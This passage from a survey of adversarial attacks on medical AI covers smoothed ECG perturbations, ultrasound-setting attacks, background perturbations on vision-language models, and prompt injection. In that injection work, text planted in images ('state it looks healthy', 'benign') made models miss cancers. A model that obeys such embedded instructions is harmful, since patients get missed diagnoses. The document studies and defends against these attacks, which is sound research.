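Blurring the tiles before the model reads them largely restored accuracy, but it removed detail that pathologists need. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the attack with the blur included, the new pattern worked despite it. Another defence, which adds specially trained inputs to the model, raised UNI2-h's accuracy under attack only from 12.3% to 14.4%, and it lowered Prov-GigaPath's accuracy from 48.7% to 10.0%.

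A detector trained to recognise these patterns did much better, catching 99.8% of attacked tiles and wrongly flagging 0.5% of clean ones. It would still raise about 50 false alarms on a clean slide of 10,000 tiles. But if an attacker had added the pattern to the whole slide, the detector would flag nearly all 10,000, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart. Detection would be harder if the attacker altered only the few tiles that contain the tumour.

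### Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a line over time. Ordinary PGD works badly on ECGs because it moves each point up or down by a fixed step, which leaves square corners that no heart produces. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to make the changes smooth. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2020.

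The target of the attack was a 13-layer convolutional network that sorts electrocardiogram recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke), other rhythms and noise. The data were 8,528 public recordings, each 9 to 60 seconds long. They came from a single pair of electrodes and were similar to smartwatch recordings. The network was 88% accurate on unaltered recordings.

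In their method, the altered tracing x′ is

x′ = x + (1/5) · Σ ( d ∗ Kᵢ )

where x is the original and d is a raw perturbation. The symbol ∗ means that each point in d becomes a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. K₁ to K₅ are five sets of weights, from narrow to wide. Suppose d jumps from −10 to +10 between two neighbouring points. With the narrowest weights alone, the values around the jump become −10, −8.9, −4.0, 4.0, 8.9 and 10, a slope instead of a corner.

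Smoothing a finished attack could cancel the details that made it work, so Han and colleagues included the smoothing in the formula and ran PGD on d. Each step then increased the network's error after smoothing. This white-box attack changed 74% of the network's correct diagnoses. For atrial fibrillation, the attack always targeted a diagnosis of "normal", which would leave the patient untreated.

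Two clinicians, one a heart rhythm specialist, compared 250 pairs of original and altered tracings. On average, they assigned both tracings to the same class in 246.5 pairs (98.6%). When they had to pick the altered tracing from each of 100 pairs, they were right 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% with the smooth version, compared with 50% for guessing. Smoothing therefore made the alterations much harder to detect, though not impossible. A doctor who sees only the altered tracing would find them harder still to detect.

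*ECGadv* (2019) suggests why clinicians still read such tracings correctly. Three cardiologists classified 48 tracings, some original and some altered, and gave each altered version the same label as its original. They judged the rhythm mainly from the intervals between peaks, while most of the changes were in the valleys and looked like instrument noise.

Han and colleagues added random noise to one altered ECG tracing 1,000 times, smoothed the results, and found that the network misclassified all 1,000. Across the test set, 87.6% of the attacks still worked after such noise was added. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's detector relies on noise disrupting an attack, so it might do badly on ECGs, although the noise they used was not smoothed.

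### Changing the settings of an ultrasound scanner

An ultrasound scanner builds its picture from echoes, and the operator's settings affect how bright each part looks. In *Adversarial attacks on deep learning models for fatty liver disease classification*, Byra, Styczynski and colleagues (2020) changed three of these settings instead of editing pixels. One compensates for sound weakening as it travels deeper. The other two set which echo strengths appear as black and as white.

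A small change to the settings can alter pixels a lot. In one example, Byra and colleagues raised the compensation from 0.90 to 1.05 decibels per centimetre per megahertz. They also moved the black point from 10 to 11.5 decibels and the white point from 55 to 54.5. Take an echo of 30 decibels. Before the change, it has a grey level of about

255 × (30 − 10) / (55 − 10) ≈ 113

The scanner worked at about 2.5 megahertz, so at a depth of 10 cm the extra compensation adds 0.15 × 2.5 × 10 = 3.75 decibels, and the grey level becomes

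255 × (33.75 − 11.5) / (54.5 − 11.5) ≈ 132

Near the skin, the same echo would drop from 113 to about 110. A shift of 19 levels would be huge for a pixel perturbation, but here the image looks like a scan from an operator who prefers slightly different settings.

The attack was black-box. Byra and colleagues had no formula for the gradient of the loss J with respect to a setting β, so they estimated it from the model's outputs:

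∂J/∂β ≈ [ J(β + h) − J(β − h) ] / 2h

For each of the three settings, they rebuilt the image with the setting raised and lowered by a small amount h, compared the losses, and moved the setting one step in the direction that raised the loss. Each round takes six trial images. If the directions stay the same, every setting reaches its permitted limit within ten rounds, or about 60 trials, whereas Koga and Takemoto's search for a universal skin pattern could take 10 million.

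The model, an Inception-ResNet-v2, correctly classified 27 of 33 patients for fatty liver disease. The attack changed 13 of those 27 answers (48%), and in the other 14 cases it reached the limits without changing the answer. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 67%. Byra and colleagues write that the training data included these 33 patients' images, built with the original settings. The model may therefore have done better than usual with those settings and worse with any others, so they recommend training on images built with many different settings.

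An operator could cause the same error by accident, as with colour balance in skin images, but Byra and colleagues did not measure how often random settings would cause it.

### How the attacks compare

The table shows the main results for inputs beyond the three original tasks. Some budgets are in grey levels and others are in the units the researchers used.

| Input and model | Access | Largest change | Result |
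|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT, VGG16 | White-box | 0.004 | Accuracy 75.4% to 25.6% |
| Mammograms, VGG16 | White-box | 0.004 | Accuracy 76.4% to 23.9% |
| Brain MRI, VGG16 | White-box | 0.004 | Accuracy 93.6% to 6.4% |
| Kidney cancer slides, ResNet | White-box | 0.0015 | AUROC 0.960 to 0.429 |
| Kidney cancer slides, vision transformer | White-box | 0.0015 | AUROC 0.958 to 0.827 |
| Bowel tissue tiles, UNI2-h | White-box | 20 grey levels | Accuracy 97.4% to 12.3% |
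| Bowel tissue tiles, Virchow2 | Black-box | 20 grey levels | Accuracy 97.2% to 25.5% |
| ECG, 13-layer network | White-box | 10 signal units, smoothed | 74% of correct answers changed |
| Liver ultrasound, Inception-ResNet-v2 | Black-box, using outputs | Limits on three settings | 48% of correct answers changed |

Undefended networks of several designs are clearly vulnerable to white-box attacks on scans, slides and heart signals too. The transformer's performance dropped less, but that attack used changes too faint to survive in an ordinary image file.

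The sizes of the changes cannot be used to rank the inputs by safety, because nobody can convert 10 units of an ECG signal, or half a decibel on a scanner, into a change in grey levels that would look equally suspicious to a doctor. The black-box results are also specific to their conditions, since the pathology pattern transferred between models that had learned from similar images, and the ultrasound attack needed the model's outputs.

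The opportunities for tampering also differ between inputs. An attacker could alter an ECG on its way from a smartwatch to a server, or a CT scan on a hospital network, as Mirsky and colleagues did when they forged tumours. Han and colleagues recommend systems that certify a recording from the device onwards, which would expose both kinds of tampering. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could even etch a pattern into the glass of a pathology slide, but they did not build one. The pattern would have to line up with the tiles into which the software later divides the scanned image, each about a tenth of a millimetre wide.

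A laboratory that suspects tampering with a slide image can scan the slide again because it still has the tissue, whereas repeating an X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation. If the new scan passes the detector, the fault was in the stored file or the network. If it fails, scanning a clean reference slide will show whether the scanner caused the problem. With ultrasound, certifying the file would not help, because the misleading image comes unaltered from the scanner. A clinic would instead have to record the settings with each image, or keep the raw echoes and rebuild the image with standard settings before the model reads it.

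## General models that read medical images and text

Most of the systems in the earlier sections perform one task and have a fixed list of possible answers. A general vision-language model such as GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro answers in ordinary sentences and can describe a mole, a chest X-ray or a holiday photograph.

### From pixels to words

A vision-language model joins a vision encoder to a large language model. The encoder converts the picture into the form in which the language model handles text (*Medical-Checklist*, 2026). It usually cuts the picture into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers, called a token. One public encoder takes images of 336 × 336 pixels and uses squares 14 pixels wide, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. The language model processes these together with the tokens for the words of the question.

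The model then writes its answer one token at a time. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, give the probability of a whole answer y as

π(y | I, x) = π(y₁ | I, x) · π(y₂ | I, x, y₁) · π(y₃ | I, x, y₁, y₂) · …

where I is the image and x is the question. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a small shift at one word can change the rest of the report. Suppose the model has written "The X-ray shows" and gives "no" a probability of 0.55 and "a" a probability of 0.45. If an attack swaps those two numbers, "a" becomes the likelier next word, and the sentence then has to name a finding.

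The encoder is an obvious target because open models often reuse public encoders. An attacker can therefore compute a perturbation using the encoder alone, as in Arakelyan and colleagues' backbone attack. The same perturbation may also transfer to commercial models.

Attack success is harder to define when a model writes free text. An attack on a two-class model succeeds if it changes a correct answer to the wrong one. An attack on a model that writes reports might only change "mild" to "moderate" or remove one finding of five, and the evaluator has to decide whether that counts as success. Attackers can also put written instructions in the image, since these models can read them and may follow them.

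### A perturbation in the background

MedFocusLeak, an attack by Ghosh and colleagues, alters only the parts of the image that a doctor has little reason to study. A segmentation program outlines the region that matters for the diagnosis, and the attack picks the ten largest squares outside it. It can change each pixel value in those squares by up to 16/255, or 16 grey levels if the values run from 0 to 1. That is about six times the limit that Finlayson and colleagues probably used.

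GPT-4 first writes a false report by making small edits to the true one, such as changing "left" to "right". The attack puts this text on a blank white picture, which it develops into a target image. It then takes 300 small steps to make the altered X-ray or skin image resemble that target in the eyes of four public encoders, all versions of a model called CLIP. The quantity it minimises is

−cos( E(τ(x′)), E(τ(x_target)) ) + λ · ( log A_fg − log A_bg )

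Here E is the encoder, τ is a random crop, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Attention is the weight a model gives to each part of the picture. A_fg is the amount of attention on the diagnostic region, and A_bg is the amount on the background. If the diagnostic region's share falls from 70% to 40% and the background's rises from 30% to 60%, the value in brackets falls from 0.85 to −0.41.

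The paper's conclusion describes the attack as altering both image and text inputs. In the tests, however, each model received the same question with the altered image as with the clean one. The false text was used only in computing the perturbation.

The researchers tested the black-box attack on six models with 1,000 images of several kinds. The table gives its average score for chest X-rays and dermoscopy, with the score of the best of five competing attacks in brackets.

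| Model | Chest X-ray | Dermoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B | 0.73 (0.70) | 0.81 (0.69) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.71 (0.64) | 0.73 (0.66) |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | 0.80 (0.72) | 0.63 (0.59) |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.38 (0.34) | 0.42 (0.34) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 (0.36) | 0.48 (0.42) |
| GPT-5 | 0.46 (0.37) | 0.51 (0.41) |

These figures are average scores, not success rates. GPT-4 compared each model's answer on the altered image with its answer on the clean one and scored the change from 0 to 1. A plausible change to a critical detail scores 0.9 or more, but an answer with no meaningful change still scores 0.2 to 0.3. If unchanged answers score 0.25 and successful attacks 0.9, GPT-5's average of 0.46 means that the attack worked on about a third of the X-rays, not 46% of them.

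Very low scores are also misleading, because the judge scores the new answer near zero when it describes a different kind of scan or brings in unrelated conditions. One competing attack averaged 0.08 on GPT-5's X-ray answers, well below the score for no change, so it may often have produced badly wrong reports that the scoring didn't reward.

The score also doesn't account for the true diagnosis, so an attack counts as a success even if it corrects the model's misreading of the clean image. A model may give different answers when asked twice about the same clean image, but Ghosh and colleagues give no score for such a pair of answers. In a separate test on 100 chest X-rays, they did count wrong classes, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on BioMedLlama-Vision. But like Curl and colleagues, they don't report how often the model was wrong before the attack.

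The claim that the changes are imperceptible is too strong. Three medical interns gave the altered images an average rating of 3.5 out of 5, where 3 means noticeable changes and 5 means indistinguishable from the original. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the average score over all image types was 0.33 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.25 for MedVLM-R1, which is about what an attack with no effect would get.

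The same judge scored all six attacks, and MedFocusLeak beat the others on every model in the table, so the perturbations probably change some of the reports that GPT-5 and Gemini write. It is unknown how many diagnoses they change from right to wrong.

### Instructions hidden in the image

Prompt injection means slipping an instruction into material that the model will read. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested it on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, three each of liver CT, MRI and ultrasound, melanoma photographs, endoscopy and tissue slides. The user asked the model to describe the image, and the injected instruction was to name the organ but "state it looks healthy".

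The researchers put this text in the written prompt, in the image itself, or in another image sent just before it. They counted an answer as harmful if it missed the cancer, unless it stated that the model had ignored the cancer as instructed.

| Model | Cancers missed without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
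| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

In the low-contrast version, the text was hard for a person to see, with letters only 17 grey levels brighter than the nearly black background. GPT-4o and Reka Core did about as badly as with high-contrast text. Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of cancers, compared with 69% when the contrast was high. It probably couldn't read the faint text, since it missed more cancers with no injection at all. That difference also shows how much these percentages can vary with 18 patients.

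Two defences mostly failed. Adding a sentence about high ethical standards cut the success rate of injections on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not help the other three models. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer against the same image, with the same text in it, did not help those three either.

Every patient had cancer, so the study could not measure false alarms. It included no retinal photographs or chest X-rays.

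### Why text differs from noise

A gradient-based perturbation makes the encoder misread the image, whereas in prompt injection the encoder reads the injected text correctly and the model follows it as an instruction. The attacker needs no weights, gradients or surrogate model, because any model that can read English is vulnerable to the same sentence. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that prompt injection has advantages over gradient-based attacks on large models and takes little computing power. Adversarial training with PGD, as in SafeMed-R1, gives no reason to expect a model to ignore an injected instruction.

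Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, measured this difference inside three encoders. They added phrases such as "benign lesion, no malignancy" to skin photographs and recorded how the encoder's description of each photograph moved. Their measure is

capture = cos(shift, phrase) − average of cos(shift, unrelated phrases)

The score is positive when the image's description moves towards the meaning of the added words, and near zero when it moves in no particular direction. In BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on medical material, the injected text scored 0.37. Blur and compression scored 0.02, although they moved the description almost as far (0.30, compared with 0.36 for the text). A matching overlay without diagnostic content scored 0.04, so covering part of the picture did not cause the text's high score.

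The effect depends on the size of the letters. It rose sharply when they were between 6 and 10 pixels tall at the encoder's input. If software shrinks a photograph from 3,000 pixels wide to 224, letters 35 pixels tall end up at 2.6 pixels, too small to read. Cropping the photograph to the lesion before shrinking it can keep them legible.

Paul and colleagues built a system that looks up similar skin photographs with known diagnoses and passes them to a vision-language model. When the system cropped the photograph before searching, the look-up and the model gave the same wrong answer in 55% of attacked cases, compared with 35% when it searched with the whole photograph. A doctor who took agreement between the two as confirmation would therefore be misled more often by the version that crops, even though both versions were about equally accurate on clean images.

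### One word on a skin image

Injected text can mislead a model by acting as a false label, which *QuISE* (2026) distinguishes from text that redirects the model. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested false labels on 52 dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive, half melanomas and half moles. They wrote "benign" in a corner of each melanoma image and "malign" in a corner of each mole image. In another version, they put the word in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the pixels.

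| Model | Accuracy, clean | Word in the image | Word in the metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The models copied the planted word almost every time. Their stated confidence hardly fell, and GPT-5.4's rose. On clean images, they changed their answers in 15% to 25% of cases over three attempts. Under attack, they gave the same wrong answer nearly every time, so asking again would not expose the problem.

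Accuracy near 0% is a worst case, as Güler and colleagues acknowledge, because the attacker knew every diagnosis and always planted the opposite one. If the attacker had planted diagnoses at random, a model that copied them would have scored about 50%. The models were also poor at the task even without an attack. Guessing would score 50% on this set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas. A model that can barely tell a melanoma from a mole gets more information from a written label than from anything else in the picture. A better model might follow the label less often.

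Stripping the metadata before upload would block one of these routes. Paul and colleagues tried to catch words in the picture with text-detection software, which flagged 83% of their altered photographs and 5% of clean ones. However, many legitimate medical images also contain text.

Misleading words in the question can also cause errors. Park and Park (2026), in *When Prompts Mislead*, asked a small ophthalmology model to tell bleeding from drusen in retinal photographs. With the lesion outlined, the model was right 75% of the time. Accuracy fell to 46% when the prompt also named the wrong finding, and was lower still when the model was asked to reason step by step. An attacker would need to control the prompt to exploit this, but a mistaken referral note might have the same effect by accident.

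In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026), Zhang, Qadir and colleagues overlaid false text on surgical videos. When the text stayed on screen throughout, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% to 50% and o4-mini-high's from 65% to 24%. Step-by-step reasoning before answering had mixed effects on a smaller set of attacked clips showing bleeding. It lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy from 50% to 37% but raised Qwen 2.5-VL's from 42% to 67%.

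Training on misleading text is a more direct defence. In *Aloe-Vision*, Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) trained a version of their medical model on 17,200 examples with false captions, legends and suggested answers. They took all the examples from one collection of fracture images to test whether the training would also help with other kinds of image. They present their models as more robust, but conclude that current models remain vulnerable to misleading input.

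### Errors without an attacker

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical images degraded with blur, noise, compression and scanner faults. It did not search for the most damaging version of each image, as an attack would. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on questions about the images fell by 36.1 percentage points from 67.0%, while the other four models lost less than 8 points.

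*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on unaltered images of typical and rare anatomy, such as a hand with six fingers. Average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy, where medical students scored 83%. The models gave the answer for typical anatomy even when the image showed something rare. The paper calls these images "natural adversarial", but they are not adversarial examples in the sense used here.

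### Newer models

Newer versions have replaced GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and all the models that Clusmann and colleagues attacked. Results can become outdated within months. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could judge if the anatomy in two medical images matched. GPT-6 scored over 85% in almost every setting, while models only a few months older were barely better than chance in some settings.

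Better vision could make a model either harder or easier to attack. A model that recognises melanomas reliably may depend less on a word in the corner of the image, but it may also read fainter and smaller lettering, as the contrast between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus suggests. Finding out which effect is larger would require repeating Güler and colleagues' test on GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4, but not against an attack. They used software to erase lesions from 219 images, including chest X-rays, brain scans and colonoscopy pictures, and asked the models whether the finding was present. The nine commercial models still reported it on 41% to 62% of the erased images. None reported a finding on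 a blank grey picture, so the question alone did not produce the answer.

Some of those reports may have been right, because the erasing was imperfect. Specialists checked 36 of the erased images and still saw the finding in 16. On the other 20, the models reported it 43% of the time on average. The models may have been responding to surrounding tissue or to traces of the lesion. A forger who removes a tumour from an image, as Mirsky and colleagues did, might therefore fool a radiologist while the model still reports cancer. That would be poor protection, since the same models reported findings on 9% to 31% of unedited images without a lesion.

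## Motives, recorded incidents and rules

Researchers carried out all the attacks described in the earlier sections. Whether anyone else would attempt one depends on who gains from a wrong diagnosis and whether they have an easier way to get it. Finlayson and colleagues spent much of their 2018 paper on who would gain, and the motives they described were mostly financial.

### The fraud argument

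The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate put the cost of medical fraud in 2011 as high as $272 billion. Much of it needs no special technology. In upcoding, for example, a doctor or hospital bills for a more expensive service than the one they provided. Insurers use software to look for unjustified claims and often require a particular test result before they pay. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation of some diagnoses too. If insurers did, anyone who could secretly control the algorithm's answer could control the payment.

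They expected a similar change in drug approval. Regulators increasingly accept indirect measures of a drug's benefit, such as a tumour shrinking on a scan, and software may come to make those measurements. A single cancer drug can earn more than a billion dollars within four years of approval.

In their 2019 article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues added examples that are harder to call fraud. The Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject that combination. It suggested billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is accurate, but the doctor has chosen the codes to get the claim approved.

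The article takes such practices as a sign that the incentives for more sophisticated attacks may already exist. They are also a reason to doubt that anyone needs those attacks yet, since a dishonest clinic has no reason to learn gradient-based methods while choosing the right billing codes still works. The article reports that many insurers were starting to ask for images and text as proof, but its example of a melanoma classifier that approves or rejects surgery is hypothetical.

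### Altering an image or swapping it

A doctor who needs a picture of a melanoma could submit another patient's, but an insurer could detect the substitution because, according to Finlayson and colleagues, retinal photographs, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The insurer could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones and search past claims for the same person's image under another name. A perturbed image of the actual patient would pass both checks because the perturbation leaves the blood vessels or ribs where they were.

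This argument is stronger for eyes and chests than for skin. If a patient has a new mole, the insurer has no earlier picture of it, and a magnified close-up shows little else that could identify the patient. A picture of someone else's melanoma would pass the first check, and it would also pass the second if nobody had submitted pictures of that other person before. Swapping would therefore remain easy in dermatology, where the most detailed fraud scenario is set.

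### Four scenarios

#### Unnecessary skin surgery

American dermatologists often earn a fee for each procedure. One in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that tries to prevent such operations by running every mole picture through a classifier before paying for surgery. In their scenario, a dermatologist adds a perturbation to pictures of borderline moles so that the classifier labels them melanoma. A human reviewer could hardly call that label wrong, because the moles are borderline.

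The doctor in this scenario controls the camera and the file but doesn't have the insurer's model, so the attack has to be black-box. In the 2018 experiment, the skin classifier still got 37.9% of images right under black-box PGD, although the surrogate had the same architecture. Taking more photographs until one passes would be simpler than such an attack. The *Science* article notes that a dermatologist could hold the camera at any angle, which makes a misleading rotation hard to call fraud.

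The pathologist, who normally examines the tissue after surgery, could also expose the doctor's fraud. Suppose half of the moles that the insurer's software approves for removal usually turn out to be melanomas. A clinic with 100 honest claims and 100 fraudulent ones would find about 50 melanomas in 200 removals instead of the usual 100, a gap too large to be chance. With only ten fraudulent claims, it would find 50 in 110 removals instead of 55, and nobody would notice. An insurer that compares its payments with the pathology reports could therefore catch fraud on the Florida scale, but not occasional fraud.

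#### A drug trial

In the second scenario, a regulator requires trials to use a deep learning system to measure tumours on chest scans. The company running the trial perturbs the scans so that the drug seems to work. Finlayson and colleagues say this would succeed even if the company later published the images.

A company has a strong motive and may handle all the scans itself, so access is less of a problem than in the skin scenario. But releasing the scans publicly would be riskier than they suggest. Suppose a tumour is 50 mm wide before and after treatment, and the attack makes the software report 30 mm afterwards. The tumour in the image would be no smaller, so any radiologist who measured it would still get 50 mm. A second program might also give a different measurement from the first. The attack would be safer for the company on tumours with blurred edges, where readers already disagree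 by a few millimetres, but it could then shift each measurement only slightly.

#### An insurer that wants fewer operations

In the third scenario, official guidelines require an insurer to pay for vitrectomy, an operation inside the eye, whenever a deep learning system confirms diabetic retinopathy. The insurer adds perturbations to mildly positive photographs so that fewer patients qualify.

This is the least convincing of the four. Surgeons mainly use vitrectomy for advanced disease, so few patients with mild retinopathy would be candidates. The insurer would also need to alter the photographs before another company's software read them, and the eye doctor would still have the originals. An insurer that wants to pay less can reject claims openly and wait to see who appeals.

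#### A patch on the lens

In the last scenario, an ophthalmologist sticks an adversarial patch to the camera lens, and another company's software then labels every patient as diseased. A security check that starts when the camera records the picture would find nothing wrong, because the patch is already in the original and the doctor never alters a file.

The 2018 experiment did not test a patch on a lens, where the patch would be out of focus and lose its fine detail. Stickers on a tablet's camera did mislead three skin cancer apps, but it is unclear whether the computed pattern or the film itself caused the errors. A doctor could avoid suspicion by removing the patch for most patients, so checking for a high rate of positive results might not expose the fraud.

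### Does the change have to be invisible?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product that an attacker could beat only with an altered input nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. They point out that an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which always works and is easier than making the subtle changes researchers often imagine.

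Attackers can be classified by what they are free to change. Some have to keep an image indistinguishable from a given original, some only have to preserve its content, and some can submit anything that looks genuine. A dermatologist trying to deceive an insurer has more freedom than most medical experiments allow, because the insurer never sees an original and the picture only has to look like a real photograph of the patient's mole. The dermatologist can choose which mole to photograph, change the lighting and alter the picture much more than the 2018 experiment allowed. Tests that allow only tiny changes to an image therefore underestimate what such an attacker could do.

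An altered image mainly has to look natural on its own. Making the change too small to see would not hide it from someone who also has the original, because comparing the two files by computer would reveal even a change of one grey level.

Gilmer and colleagues also question whether a hardened model is worth having if it does worse on ordinary inputs. Finlayson and colleagues see the same trade-off as an ethical problem in medicine. The hardened ConvNeXt model for skin images gives an idea of its size. Adversarial training cost it 5.5 percentage points of accuracy on clean images and gained it 61.1 points under a strong attack. If *q* is the share of images under attack, hardening reduces the total number of errors only when

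61.1 · *q* > 5.5 · (1 − *q*)

which means that *q* has to be above about 8%. That is far more than any clinic is likely to face, although a single error caused on purpose may do more harm than an ordinary one. For an insurer's fraud check, the share could be higher, because the people who submit the images have a reason to alter them.

### Workarounds

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objected that the *Science* article overlooks the good reasons people have for misleading software. A workaround is the opposite of an adversarial example because it changes an input to correct a wrong answer. Slee cites a study of welfare caseworkers in Ontario. When an automated system took over their decisions, they learned to enter data so that the results came closer to their own view of the client's needs and the law.

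Researchers in a laboratory can use an image's label to tell whether a change made the software's answer better or worse, but in a clinic the true diagnosis may not yet be known. If a doctor believes that a mole is a melanoma and the software classifies it as benign, altering the picture to change that result could be a fraud or a correction. The *Science* article describes a similar case, in which a doctor is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller but knows that the insurer's risk model will block it, so the doctor enters particular phrases or billing codes to get approval.

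Slee's main worry is that the proposed remedy, in which hospitals check that nobody has altered the data, would prevent workarounds along with fraud and leave doctors less room to use their own judgement. Meanwhile, the insurer could keep using a system that refuses too many claims. Slee also says the article treats doctors as the likely attackers and neglects insurers, though the 2018 paper did include the vitrectomy scenario.

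This argument is good for billing codes and written notes, where doctors have to fit untidy cases into fixed categories, but it is weaker for images. An altered photograph stays in the patient's record, and the next program to read it may also get the diagnosis wrong. Doctors can disagree with software without changing the picture if the system lets them overrule it and give a reason. But an insurer has little incentive to make that quick. Slee cites an article reporting suspicions that some insurers routinely refuse covered treatments because they know few doctors have time to appeal. Checks on images would be fairer if the insurer also had to offer a fast appeal to a human reviewer.

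### Recorded incidents

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that advanced adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". Public evidence since then is limited. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) quotes Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, as saying there are no published data on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. Chen was speaking of cyberattacks in general. Neither article describes a confirmed adversarial attack on a clinical imaging system.

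Hospitals face many other attacks, including ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. European health-care providers had at least 289 cybersecurity incidents in 2024, and ransomware accounted for an estimated 71% of those that disrupted patient care. In the United States, the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in health care in 2025. An intruder who has reached a hospital's image archive can probably make more money through ransomware than by changing a diagnosis.

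The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have happened. Ransomware attackers have to reveal themselves to get paid, but an adversarial attack looks like an ordinary software error. A retinal classifier that is right 91% of the time makes about 900 errors in 10,000 images, and that number commonly varies by about 30 in either direction by chance alone, so ten successful attacks would not noticeably change it. To find them, the hospital would need to have kept the original files, or some other proof of what the camera recorded, from the start.

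### Protecting the image from camera to model

An image passes through many systems between the camera and the model. Healthcare in Europe lists the scanner, the image archive, the workstation and the reporting software among the points where data are at risk. Photographs from ordinary cameras used to stay on one computer or in a paper folder. *10 Steps to Strategically Build and Implement your Enterprise Imaging System*, a 2019 white paper, describes how hospitals now send them directly over the network to a central archive.

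#### Hashes and signatures

Both Finlayson papers suggest that the camera or scanner should compute a hash of each image as soon as it records it. A common type of hash is 256 bits long, and changing one pixel from 120 to 121 changes about half of those bits. Before the diagnostic model reads the file, software computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one. This check detects a perturbation however faint or clever it is, and an untouched file always passes.

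An intruder with access to both the file and the stored hash could replace them together. A digital signature prevents this because the camera signs the hash with a secret key that never leaves the device. The intruder could compute a new hash for the altered image but couldn't sign it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, a 2020 review, includes signatures and hidden watermarks among the safeguards for image archives.

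Hospitals also change files for good reasons, such as compressing a picture or removing a patient's name, and each change alters the file's hash. The practical solution is to check the original file first and let trusted software do any resizing afterwards. That software needs protection too, because an attacker could add a perturbation after the check.

| Where someone changes the image | Example | Does a signature made at capture reveal it? | Does access control stop it? |
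|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the camera | Ink on the skin, a patch on the lens | No | No |
| In the scanner's settings | Altered brightness on an ultrasound scan | No, unless the clinic checks the settings | Only if it limits who can change them |
| On the network or in the archive | A perturbation or a forged tumour | Yes | It stops outsiders but not authorised staff |
| After the check, just before the model | A universal perturbation added by malicious code | No | Only if it protects the AI software too |

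A dermatologist who wants to commit fraud is an authorised user, so access control does little to stop them. A digital signature would reveal later changes to the file, but not that the original photograph was misleading. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest having an independent organisation process the raw images, so that neither the doctor nor the insurer can alter them on the way. Detecting a patch on the lens would require inspecting the camera or photographing the patient again with a different one.

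#### The radiologists' guidelines

*Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current guidelines of the American College of Radiology (ACR) and SIIM. Four contributors presented them at SIIM's 2026 meeting. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, the guidelines replace a 2019 document and recommend encryption, backups and several layers of access control. They also advise hospitals to install security updates, disable unused ports and allow only approved programs to run.

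These measures mainly target break-ins and ransomware, but they would also make it harder for an outsider to reach the images. On AI, the guidelines advise "monitoring for adversarial threats", in the words of Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity*. That phrase could mean hostile people in general as well as adversarial examples. According to Hardner's *Mitigating Cyber Risk* (2026), the guidelines also warn that an outside AI or cloud service can become a single point of failure. If one company's software reads images for a hundred hospitals, an intruder at that company could affect all of them.

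According to The ICE Community, the ACR also approved separate advice in 2026 on using imaging AI, and its data science institute described a registry, Assess-AI, that helps hospitals monitor how well their AI performs. Such monitoring might reveal a universal perturbation that changes most of a clinic's results, but it would probably miss a few altered files.

### What US regulators require

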